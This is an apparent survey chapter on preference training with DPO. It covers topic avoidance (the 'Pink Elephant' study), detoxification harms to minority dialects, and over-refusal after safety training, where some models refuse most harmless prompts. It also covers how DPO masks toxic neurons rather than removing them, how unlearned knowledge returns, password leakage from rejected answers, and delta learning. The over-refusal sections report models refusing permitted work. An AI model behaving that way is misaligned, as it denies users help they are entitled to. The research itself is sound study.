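The paper's example is a chatbot that helps British students apply to British universities and has no up-to-date information about any others. In the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the developer tells the chatbot not to discuss American universities and to respond with something about British ones instead. A student brings up Stanford. In the bad answer, the chatbot praises Stanford and asks which of its programs interest the student. In the good answer, it declines to discuss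 American universities and offers help with British ones.

Castricato and colleagues call the forbidden subject the Pink Elephant and the alternative the Grey Elephant, because people find it hard not to think of a pink elephant once someone has mentioned one. A similar problem may arise with language models, since a prompt has to name a subject to forbid it, and naming it can make the model more likely to mention it.

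### From a bad answer to a preference pair

GPT-4 generated 200 everyday topics and then about 2,500 pairs of similar but competing things, such as Nike and Adidas, or the Taj Mahal and the Ellora Caves. The researchers removed unsuitable pairs by hand. StableBeluga2-70B, an open model, then outlined and wrote conversations that drift from the permitted subject to the forbidden one. Each conversation ends with an answer in which the chatbot mentions the forbidden subject, and this answer became the rejected response.

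The same model then criticised the answer and rewrote it without the forbidden subject, steering the conversation back to the alternative. This rewrite became the preferred response. The researchers had to hide the plan from the model during this step, because otherwise it tended to leave the mention in. They discarded conversations in which the chatbot mentioned the subject too early, failed to mention it in the original last answer, or still mentioned it in the rewritten one. The dataset contains 162,000 conversations, or about 65 for each pair of subjects.

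The criticise-and-rewrite step comes from Constitutional AI. In that earlier method, a model revises its answers to follow written principles, and a later stage ranks newly sampled answers. Direct Principle Feedback skips the ranking and runs DPO on the original and rewritten answers. This gives the developer more control over how the two answers differ. In most pairs, the main difference should be the mention of the unwanted subject.

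### Mention rates before and after training

Castricato and colleagues trained OpenHermes-7B and OpenHermes-13B, two chat models built on Llama 2. They used $\beta = 0.5$, a fairly high value, to keep the models otherwise close to their starting point. They stopped after one epoch. For the 7B model, two more epochs raised the success rate on validation data only from 80.2% to 82.8%.

The test used conversations about a held-out 2% of the subject pairs. Each model wrote a new last answer to each conversation, with and without the instruction to avoid the subject, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer mentioned it. On 200 sample answers, GPT-4 agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5% of the time.

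| Model | Mentions without the instruction | Mentions with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Each figure is uncertain by about one percentage point. Before DPO, the instruction had no effect on mentions in the larger OpenHermes model and slightly increased them in the smaller one. The Pink Elephant effect is therefore weak here, and the clearer finding is that the instruction didn't work. After DPO, the instruction cut mentions by about half, a much larger reduction than in Llama-2-13B-Chat and close to the one in GPT-4.

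The remaining mentions may not all be failures. In some test conversations, the user asks about the forbidden subject directly, and the judge is instructed to count any direct or indirect mention. By that standard, even the good answer about British universities would fail, because the chatbot names American universities when it declines to discuss them.

The models' general ability hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the 7B model went from 5.19 to 5.28 and the 13B model from 6.28 to 6.09. Their average scores on four standard benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points respectively.

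### Avoiding a subject when told to, or always

From these pairs, a model could learn to avoid a subject when the prompt forbids it (conditional avoidance), or to avoid the subjects it saw in training regardless of the prompt (unconditional avoidance). A model that learned unconditional avoidance would serve the British students well, but it would also be reluctant to tell an American student about Stanford.

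The training data don't rule out that the model learned to avoid these subjects even without an instruction. Every conversation included an instruction to avoid something, so no pair rewarded the model for mentioning a subject when it was allowed to. But the data do favour learning to avoid a subject only when told to, because the forbidden subject kept changing while the instruction was always there and always named the subject to avoid.

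The first column of the table shows that training didn't reduce how often the models mentioned the subjects when the instruction was absent, so it hadn't made them generally evasive. The second column shows that they had learned to apply the instruction to new pairs of subjects, which is good evidence for conditional avoidance.

But the test pairs don't overlap with the training pairs, so the evaluation can't show whether the models avoid the trained subjects even without an instruction to do so. For example, one training pair was Martin Luther King Jr. and Malcolm X. Testing whether the models had become reluctant to discuss whichever man was forbidden would require asking about him without that instruction. The first column may also miss smaller changes, since models as different as OpenHermes-7B and GPT-4 all score 33% or 34% on it.

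The evaluation also does not measure how far the avoidance spreads once the instruction is in place. A chatbot that responded to an instruction not to discuss American universities by refusing to discuss any universities would get a perfect score. Castricato and colleagues read the outputs and found most of the redirections graceful, but they left to future work the question of how avoidance generalises.

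The experiment also can't show how much of the result came from the rejected answers, because it didn't include a run that only raised the probability of the rewritten answers, as SFT would. Castricato and colleagues thought the conversations unsuitable for SFT because in many of them the user raises the forbidden subject and the chatbot has to steer away from it.

### Detoxification in 2021

Avoidance could spread too far even before DPO existed. In 2021, two groups examined methods for making language models less toxic, none of which used a preference loss, and found that the models got worse at handling text by and about minorities.

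Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2's output less toxic. One fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments. The other three left its weights unchanged and used a classifier or a second model to steer or filter its output. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With one of the steering methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

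Detoxification also made the models worse at handling African American English. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on tweets in that dialect as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. As Xu and colleagues strengthened another of the steering methods, the ratio rose to almost 400. Human judges also found that the detoxified models were worse at continuing prompts in African American English, most often because they changed the subject.

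In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed toxic documents from the training data. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents, and the resulting 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third its size trained on unfiltered data. Filtering raised the loss for text about every group, but not equally. The unfiltered model had predicted text about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered model was worse at predicting text about female actors than male ones. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest to predict before filtering. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for those in White-Aligned English.

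Both research groups trace the damage to the toxicity labels. Annotators often mistake African American English for abuse, and real abuse often mentions the minority it targets, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minorities as signs of toxicity. Xu and colleagues expected the same problem in any method that relies on such labels. Preference training is also vulnerable, because if rejected answers mention a group more often than preferred ones do, a model can widen the margin by avoiding the group.

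### Over-refusal after safety training

When avoidance spreads in today's chat models, it usually appears as over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal can occur without training on rejected answers. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) used SFT to train five models that handle Arabic only on refusals of harmful prompts. Within ten steps of 32 examples each, three of the models refused at least 96% of harmless prompts. Adding many helpful answers to the training data lowered the rate to between 14% and 23%.

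They then applied DPO to these better-balanced models, using 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. For the harmful prompts, a refusal was always preferred to a harmful answer. For the harmless prompts, they built two versions of the data, one with a weaker helpful answer as the rejected answer and the other with a refusal. Nothing else in the data changed, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the rejected answer. The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused by the four models that have direct measurements for both versions.

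| Model | Before DPO | After DPO, rejecting helpful answers | After DPO, rejecting refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5% | 17.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% | 17.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 14.7% | 13.8% |

Training against refusals of harmless prompts did little to reduce them, and in Llama they became slightly more common. Most of the change looks like a general shift in how readily each model refuses, since the two Qwen models also refused fewer harmful prompts after DPO and Llama refused more of them. These results come from single runs, and DPO can be erratic. In another Llama run, the model refused 74.8% of harmless prompts.

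The choice of test also matters. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made harmless prompts in 60 languages by replacing only the dangerous words in harmful ones. They trained several models with SFT on refusals and helpful answers, then with DPO on pairs sampled from the models' own outputs. They measured over-refusal on these matched prompts and on OR-Bench, an independent collection of prompts that look harmful but are meant to be safe.

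| Model | Matched prompts: start, SFT, DPO | OR-Bench: start, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3%, 13.4%, 6.3% | 82.6%, 27.4%, 34.6% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 23.2%, 13.5%, 6.0% | 83.2%, 45.6%, 38.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7%, 28.4%, 19.8% | 52.5%, 26.4%, 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5%, 14.1%, 5.3% | 4.6%, 35.7%, 24.8% |

DPO reduced refusals of the matched prompts in every model, but on OR-Bench it increased refusals in two of the four. A developer who tested only on prompts built like the training data would have missed the increase. Both tests are imperfect, though. A judge model classified about 20% of the supposedly harmless OR-Bench prompts as harmful, and human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked among the matched prompts.

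Most of the loss of general ability came before DPO. Olmo and Llama lost 6 to 7 points on MMLU during SFT, which doesn't train against any answer, and DPO then changed their scores by less than 2 points in either direction. However, the study can't separate the effects of the rejected answers from those of the preferred answers.

DPO appears to have clearly succeeded in an experiment in Hausa. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on translated safety data. The model refused 9.6% of harmless prompts before training, 40.5% after SFT on 3,000 refusals, and 11.0% after DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model when to refuse.

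The other results suggest a less favorable explanation, that DPO may have undone much of what SFT had taught, perhaps by making all fluent Hausa answers less likely, including the preferred ones. SFT had made the model's refusals more fluent, but after DPO about 95% of them were low quality, as at the start. Helpfulness on harmless prompts also returned to within a tenth of a point of its original level. Lemofouet and colleagues don't report the log probabilities that would show whether the preferred answers became less likely. The refusal rate on harmful prompts doesn't help distinguish between the explanations either, because it was 100% throughout, even for the original model, which often failed to engage with Hausa prompts at all.

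Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, come closer to separating the effects of preferred and rejected answers. They trained two models to refuse harmful prompts, using three methods: SFT, DPO, and DOOR, which combines SFT on the refusals with an NPO term against the harmful answers. All three methods also included ordinary SFT on harmless instructions. XSTest measures refusals, and HellaSwag measures common-sense reasoning.

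| Training | XSTest refusals, Llama-3-8B | XSTest refusals, Gemma-2-2B | HellaSwag, Llama-3-8B | HellaSwag, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 42.2% | 57.7% | 53.6% |
| SFT | 39.6% | 40.0% | 56.4% | 51.3% |
| DPO | 45.6% | 43.8% | 56.4% | 47.8% |
| DOOR | 40.7% | 40.7% | 56.5% | 50.4% |

Adding training against harmful answers to SFT raised refusals by only about one point and lowered the HellaSwag score by at most one point. DPO, which also trains against harmful answers, raised refusals by 4 to 6 points over SFT and hurt Gemma's reasoning more. One difference between DPO and DOOR is that DPO's push towards refusals weakens as the margin grows, while DOOR's stays at full strength. Zhao and colleagues found that, after the opening words of a harmful answer, DPO left safe answers less likely than they had been in the original model.

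Some of the extra refusals under DPO may have been correct. Zhao and colleagues describe their 350 XSTest prompts as safe, but XSTest contains only 250 safe prompts, along with 200 unsafe ones that a model should refuse.

Safety training can make a model refuse less often, as the falling refusal rates on SORRY-Bench showed, and so can DPO on ordinary chat preferences. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO lowered refusal rates on harmful prompts by about 7 to 9 points. A refusal rate does not measure what a model knows, whether it rises or falls. None of these safety studies asked factual questions about the particular subjects the models had learned to refuse, and a broad test such as MMLU could easily miss a loss of knowledge confined to one of them.

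## What stays in the model after suppression: toxic text and memorised passwords

A model may not produce some content for at least three possible reasons. It may never have learned the content. It may have learned it before suppression and still hold it, in which case training has only made the model less likely to output it. Or it may have learned the content from the rejected answers, even as training was making those answers less likely.

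These cases can look identical in a test of the model's outputs, but a model that withholds content needs only a small internal change or a little more training to produce it, while a model that never learned it has to be taught from scratch. Evidence for the last case would be a model producing, in some other context, text that its training data contained only as an example of what not to write.

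### Neurons that promote toxic words

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the internals of GPT-2 Medium, a small model, before and after DPO training to reduce toxic text.

In this model, the hidden vector $h$ at each position passes through 24 layers, each of which adds something to it. Part of every layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the MLP adds the following sum to the hidden vector:

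$$\sum_i a_i\, v_i, \qquad a_i = \phi(k_i \cdot h)$$

The activation function $\phi$ returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and nearly zero when it is negative. The key therefore determines when a neuron is active, and the value determines what it adds. The model scores a token $z$ by the inner product $W_z \cdot h$, so a neuron whose value vector points the same way as the word vectors of swear words makes swearing more likely whenever it is active.

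To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise toxic internet comments from the last layer's hidden vectors, and it was right 94% of the time. The probe is a vector that points in a "toxic" direction, and they picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors came closest to that direction. The examples they list make swear words, insults and sexual terms more likely. Subtracting one of these value vectors from the last layer's hidden vector lowered the toxicity score of GPT-2's text from 0.45 to 0.31 on prompts chosen to bring out extreme toxicity.

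They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations normally and the rejected ones while an outside method steered it towards toxicity. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.21 and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Given the words "You are such a piece of", the trained model continued with "work" instead of an expletive, but the expletive was still its third most likely next word.

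The toxic neurons' value vectors had hardly changed, but no other weight had changed much either, so this alone is weak evidence that they survived for any special reason. However, the neurons' activity on the same prompts had changed. Small adjustments in earlier layers had added up to an offset, a fairly constant shift that moved the hidden vector away from the toxic neurons' keys.

For example, suppose a toxic neuron's key is (2, 0) and the hidden vector is (0.5, 1). Their inner product is 1, which GPT-2's activation function maps to 0.84. Adding an offset of (−0.6, 0) to the hidden vector lowers the inner product to −0.2 and the activation to −0.08, so the neuron is almost inactive even though its weights haven't changed.

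In the layers shortly before the toxic neuron that Lee and colleagues examined, most value vectors had shifted in the direction opposite to the offset. These shifts still produced the offset because most neurons are inactive at any given moment, and GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a shift by a negative activation reverses its direction, so thousands of inactive neurons each contributed a little to the offset. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty behind DPO keeps the changes this small and spread out, though a short training run would tend to do the same.

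One would also expect roughly an offset from the mathematics of DPO. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as approximately adding one fixed direction to the hidden vector. For a pair of single tokens, the direction that widens the gap is the difference between their word vectors, as in Razin and colleagues' analysis.

To check that the toxic neurons still worked, Lee and colleagues made a handful of them easier to activate, without retraining the model. Toxicity returned to its original level, which shows that the model still contained working components for producing toxic text. The result is weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed that text, because amplifying toxic neurons would probably make any model more toxic, however its toxicity had been suppressed.

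### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO works by dampening toxic neurons, dampening them manually should have about the same effect. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. Lee also co-wrote this study, which corrects the earlier study's conclusion.

The method is activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a network into another to see what they cause. Yang and colleagues ran each DPO-trained model on 1,199 prompts and recorded the average activation of every MLP neuron. They then went back to the model from before DPO, fixed a chosen set of neurons at their recorded values, left everything else alone and let it generate text. The share of DPO's effect that those neurons explain is

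$$\frac{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

where $T$ is the toxicity score. In GPT-2 Medium, patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. The share is therefore 0.080 divided by 0.335, or 24%.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share explained | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
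|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |

Under a stricter definition, a neuron counts as toxic only if the tokens it promotes most include recognisable toxic words. The share then ranges from 0.4% to 20%. Only three neurons in Gemma-2-2B met this definition.

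Network size can't fully explain the differences in share, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of MLP neurons and their shares differ by a factor of five. Size may still contribute, since 256 neurons are a smaller fraction of a larger network.

Most of the effect came from small shifts across the entire network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation $a_i$ multiplied by the overlap between its value vector and the toxic direction. Either factor can be positive or negative, which gives four groups of neurons. Lowering the activation reduces toxicity if the overlap is positive, while raising it reduces toxicity if the overlap is negative, as it is in "anti-toxic" neurons. Lee and colleagues had looked only at neurons with a positive overlap and a positive activation. In GPT-2 Medium, patching all the neurons in this group whose contribution had fallen explains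 about 41% of the effect. Adding the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations brings it to 98%.

When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups together, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two, as the last column of the table shows. This is not very surprising, because the groups contain, by definition, every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell under DPO, which is over half of all MLP neurons. In the rest, the contribution rose. DPO's effect is what remains after these opposing changes largely cancel. Patching left out the neurons whose contribution rose, which probably explains how it could reduce toxicity more than DPO did.

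The patching shows that shifts in MLP activations are enough to produce most of the effect, but not that toxicity resides only in the MLPs. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) found signs of it in attention layers as well as MLPs, early in one network and late in another.

Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without any training. They raised or lowered the activations of 55% of the MLP neurons by 1%, depending on which way each neuron's value vector pointed. In all four models, this lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO had, but made the models somewhat worse at continuing ordinary text. Because such small adjustments were enough, DPO could have lowered toxicity without deleting anything from the models.

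The two studies disagree about how DPO suppresses toxic text, but both support the view that the model can still write it. Yang and colleagues call the harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked" and infer, without testing it, that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might expose them. A mechanism this diffuse also makes the capabilities hard to remove, since a developer has no short list of neurons to delete.

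### Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

DPO against toxic text makes no promise to remove anything, but unlearning does.

Recent studies suggest that unlearning usually doesn't remove knowledge permanently. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that brief further training often restored what a model had seemed to forget after unlearning with either NPO or gradient ascent. In one set of runs, NPO lowered accuracy on the texts to be forgotten from 79% to 51%, and further training raised it to 83%. Harsher settings made the forgetting permanent but also ruined the model's other abilities, and lasting removal of the target alone was rare. According to *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), even training on unrelated material can bring knowledge back, though adding a term to the loss makes NPO's effect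 more durable. *EvoMU* (2026) reports that the effects of NPO and SimNPO fade quickly and that those of a different loss last longer.

If a model recovers forgotten knowledge after further training that includes the forgotten material, this doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, because such training would teach it to any model. The right comparison is with a model that never learned it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models they had trained themselves, some of which had never seen Korean, or never seen multiplication and division. They trained a model that had the ability until its outputs nearly matched those of a model without it, a closer match than any real unlearning method could be expected to achieve. But when they taught both models the missing ability, the one that had once had it learned much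 faster.

The researchers also trained a model from random weights to imitate the same outputs. It learned the missing ability about as slowly as the model that had never been exposed to it. The leftover knowledge was therefore in the old weights, and no test of ordinary outputs would have found it. In these experiments, the only models that learned the ability as slowly as a model never exposed to it were those whose weights had never held it.

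Activation patching is a way to look for such leftovers without retraining. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) applies it to a one-billion-parameter model and facts about TOFU's invented authors. The method inserts hidden vectors from the unlearned model into the model from before unlearning, which still contains the facts. If the earlier model's remaining layers can produce the right answer from these vectors, the vectors must still contain the information. The depth score runs from 0, where the fact is intact, to 1, where no more of it is left than in the retain model, which was trained without the forget set. A score of 0.77 best separates models trained on the forget set from models that weren't.

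| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| SFT towards "I don't know" | 0.25 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.69 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| AltPO | 0.82 |

Teaching a model to say "I don't know" leaves most of the knowledge in place. The DPO version, which also uses the true answer as a rejected response, scores far higher on knowledge removal. Training against rejected answers therefore seems to change more than the last step before the output, although each method ran with its own best settings, which may explain some of the difference.

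These scores also depend on how a developer chooses the settings. The table uses the runs that looked best by their outputs and by tests of whether the data had been in training. When depth counted as well, the best NPO run had a higher learning rate, and its score was 0.20 higher, enough to cross the threshold. "Withheld" and "removed" are thus better seen as two ends of a scale, at least for facts as recent and isolated as TOFU's. It is not yet known whether the same holds for knowledge that a model learned from thousands of documents.

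### Passwords that appeared only as rejected answers

Toxic wording and unlearned facts were in the model before anyone tried to suppress them. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) asked whether suppression can also add content to a model. A developer might catch a model using a leaked password or a bug in the company's code, and train the model against that example. The training data would then contain the secret, but only as something to avoid.

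Roger's test used random passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from a set of 26. Each password followed the word "regular" or "reverse", which marked the kind of context for the model.

| Type of password | Training after "regular" | Training after "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| Random, never repeated | write it | none |
| Useful-negative (2,432 passwords) | avoid it | write it |
| Held-out-negative (128 passwords) | avoid it | none |

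Roger trained Pythia-160M in three phases. In the first, SFT on random passwords taught the model the format, so that it gave each of the 26 tokens about the same probability. The second phase used DPO on passwords that followed the word "regular", with a random password preferred and a negative password rejected. Each negative password appeared 60 times. The third phase continued the earlier training and added SFT on the useful-negative passwords, which followed the word "reverse".

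The experiment tested how likely the model was to write the held-out-negative passwords after "reverse". No example had rewarded it for writing them in any context. If it had learned nothing from them, each of their tokens should have had a probability of 1 in 26.

Over eight runs, the average probability per token was about 4.3%, which is 13% above the chance level of about 3.8%. Random passwords, which served as a control, stayed slightly below chance. Compounded over 16 tokens, the 13% increase made a complete password roughly seven times as likely as a blind guess, but its probability was still only about 1 in $6 \times 10^{21}$. The experiment shows that information can leak this way, but no one could have recovered a password by sampling from the model.

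The leak is possible because the model has to memorise the negative passwords to satisfy the DPO objective in the second phase. A model that has memorised neither can't distinguish a random password from a negative one. If it makes all passwords less likely, the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall together and the margin stays near zero. To widen the margin, it must recognise the particular strings it should avoid, and to make the next token of such a string less likely, it must have stored which token comes next. There are 2,560 negative passwords and 17,576 possible three-token openings, so the first three tokens usually identify a single negative password. The model can then in effect apply a rule of the form "after these tokens, not that one".

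Roger calls this negative knowledge. The third phase trains the model to use this knowledge in reverse, by writing the useful-negative passwords after "reverse". The training doesn't require the model to do the same with the held-out passwords, but for a while it does so to a small degree.

The effect depended on a specific set-up. Roger froze the second half of the network during the second phase, so that the model had to store the passwords in its earlier layers, where later layers could use them for either purpose. Without the freezing, or without the two context words, the effect disappeared. It also appeared only in some of the Pythia models, and only when held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the negative ones. Even then it was temporary, and the 13% was measured when the model gave the held-out passwords their highest probability in the third phase. That phase also explicitly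 trained the model to retrieve other negative passwords, which there is no reason to do in ordinary preference training.

Roger points out that anyone who can see the model's token probabilities could look for tokens that are abnormally unlikely. If the model gives a string a much lower probability than chance would suggest, it has memorised that string. This may be a bigger risk than the model writing the string out itself.

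Negative knowledge is different from what a jailbreak usually exposes. Roger notes that a jailbroken model mostly produces things it could already write before safety training, so jailbreaks are evidence of withheld content. The held-out passwords, however, were random strings, so the model can only have learned them from the examples used to train it not to write them.

How far this carries over to real preference data depends on where the rejected answers come from. A model learns few new facts from rejected answers it wrote itself. Answers from people or other models can contain names, numbers or code that the model has never seen, though seldom repeated 60 times. Similarly, in unlearning, a developer who adds a leaked password to a forget set as a precaution, without first checking whether the model knows it, could teach the model that password, although Roger's experiment only suggests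 this possibility.

Most of what a model learns from rejected answers is also less specific than a password, and it is often useful. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) finds that plausible but wrong answers are the most effective negative examples, and that training on them makes models much better at telling such answers from correct ones.

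## Preference pairs from weak models: what the rejected answer teaches

By 2024, researchers had some evidence that lowering the probability of rejected answers can make a model better, not only safer. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared a range of training methods and found that those with a negative gradient generally beat those that only raise the probability of good responses. They attributed the advantage to speed, since a loss that pushes down specific bad responses moves probability away from them faster than one that does so only by raising the probability of good ones.

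Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a preference pair can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes, because the model learns from the difference, or delta, between the two. They set two conditions for this: SFT on the preferred answer must not improve the model, and preference training on the pair must raise the model above the preferred answer's quality.

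### Extrapolating from a difference

In their simplest test, "quality" was just the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer before training.

| Training | Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

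SFT on answers with three headings reduced the model's heading count towards three. DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two made the model add headings until nearly every word was one. Such pairs give no signal for when to stop. This is harmless when the answers differ in whether their arithmetic is correct, but it can do harm when they differ in length or formatting.

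In a second test, which used real answers, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model, so the preferred answers were at its own level. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4 gain could be partly noise, but the hypothesis predicts this order of results.

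### Matching Tülu 3 with two small models

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open eight-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT but not preference training. For the preference stage, the developers of Tülu 3 had used 271,000 prompts, answers from much larger models, and GPT-4o scoring that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts, but took all the preferred answers from one small model and all the rejected answers from an even smaller one. They always treated the answer from the larger of the two as preferred, without checking which was better. This matched GPT-4o's judgement in 80.5% of pairs.

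The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction following.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Average of the model writing the preferred answers | Average of Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no DPO) | (no DPO) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
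| Tülu 3's strong models | Tülu 3's strong models | | 63.0 |

The best weak pair matched the original data. It scored 0.4 points higher, but that lead means little because the score comes from the best of five random seeds, though Tülu 3's developers had also picked their best seed. The recipe also worked on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, raising its score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using that model's own preference data.

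Qwen 2.5 3B is weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT only on some tests, though. The two are level on average, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen scores 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore be ordinary learning from better answers. IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about form, gives clearer evidence that a weaker model's answers can help, since Tülu improved from 71.3 to 78.6 while Qwen scores 64.0. The pairs in which Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the preferred answers are clearer evidence still, because they also helped Tülu and that model is 11.4 points worse than Tülu on average.

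Training on the difference between two weak models can also make a model worse at some things. Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the best weak pair, which prefers answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak, so the preferred answers came from the less resistant model. This can't fully explain the drop, because the score also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pair, in which the larger model is more resistant. It fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts, which all these datasets share.

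### Twenty-one gaps

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 21 pairings of a larger model with a smaller one. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pairing and had GPT-4o score a sample of every model's answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Tülu's performance after DPO rose with the gap between the two models' scores until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

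The quality of the preferred answers mattered less, as long as they weren't much worse than Tülu's own. SFT, by contrast, improved Tülu only if a stronger model had written the answers, and even SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model. However, Tülu had already been through SFT on strong answers, which probably left less to gain from further SFT.

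Two pairings made Tülu worse: 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B. In both runs, the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers fell together. Geng and colleagues suggest that this does more damage when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. But 32B over 14B also pairs two strong models and didn't make Tülu worse, so strong answers alone aren't enough to cause the harm. Small differences between the paired answers may also matter, as they did in the refusal experiments.

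### Why a difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a vector $\theta$ that labels an input $x$ as 1 or 0 according to the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. If inputs are spread evenly in all directions, accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the ideal vector $\theta^*$. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° from $\theta^*$, and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° from it.

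For each input, training raises the log probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. Only their disagreements teach the student anything, and on average these move it in the direction

$$\theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

where $\theta_+$ is the better teacher's vector, $\theta_-$ is the worse teacher's, and both have length 1. The part of this difference that points towards the ideal is $\cos 54° - \cos 72°$, or 0.28. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are. Training on the better teacher's labels alone would instead pull the student towards a model with 70% accuracy.

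The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's errors and so rarely reinforce them. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student.

The theorem guarantees only a small improvement. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% and drops back below 80% if it moves roughly twice as far as the peak. The argument therefore explains why the direction can be right, but it doesn't explain a six-point gain. It also treats errors as random, whereas language models trained on similar text probably share many errors.

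### Mathematics, science and code

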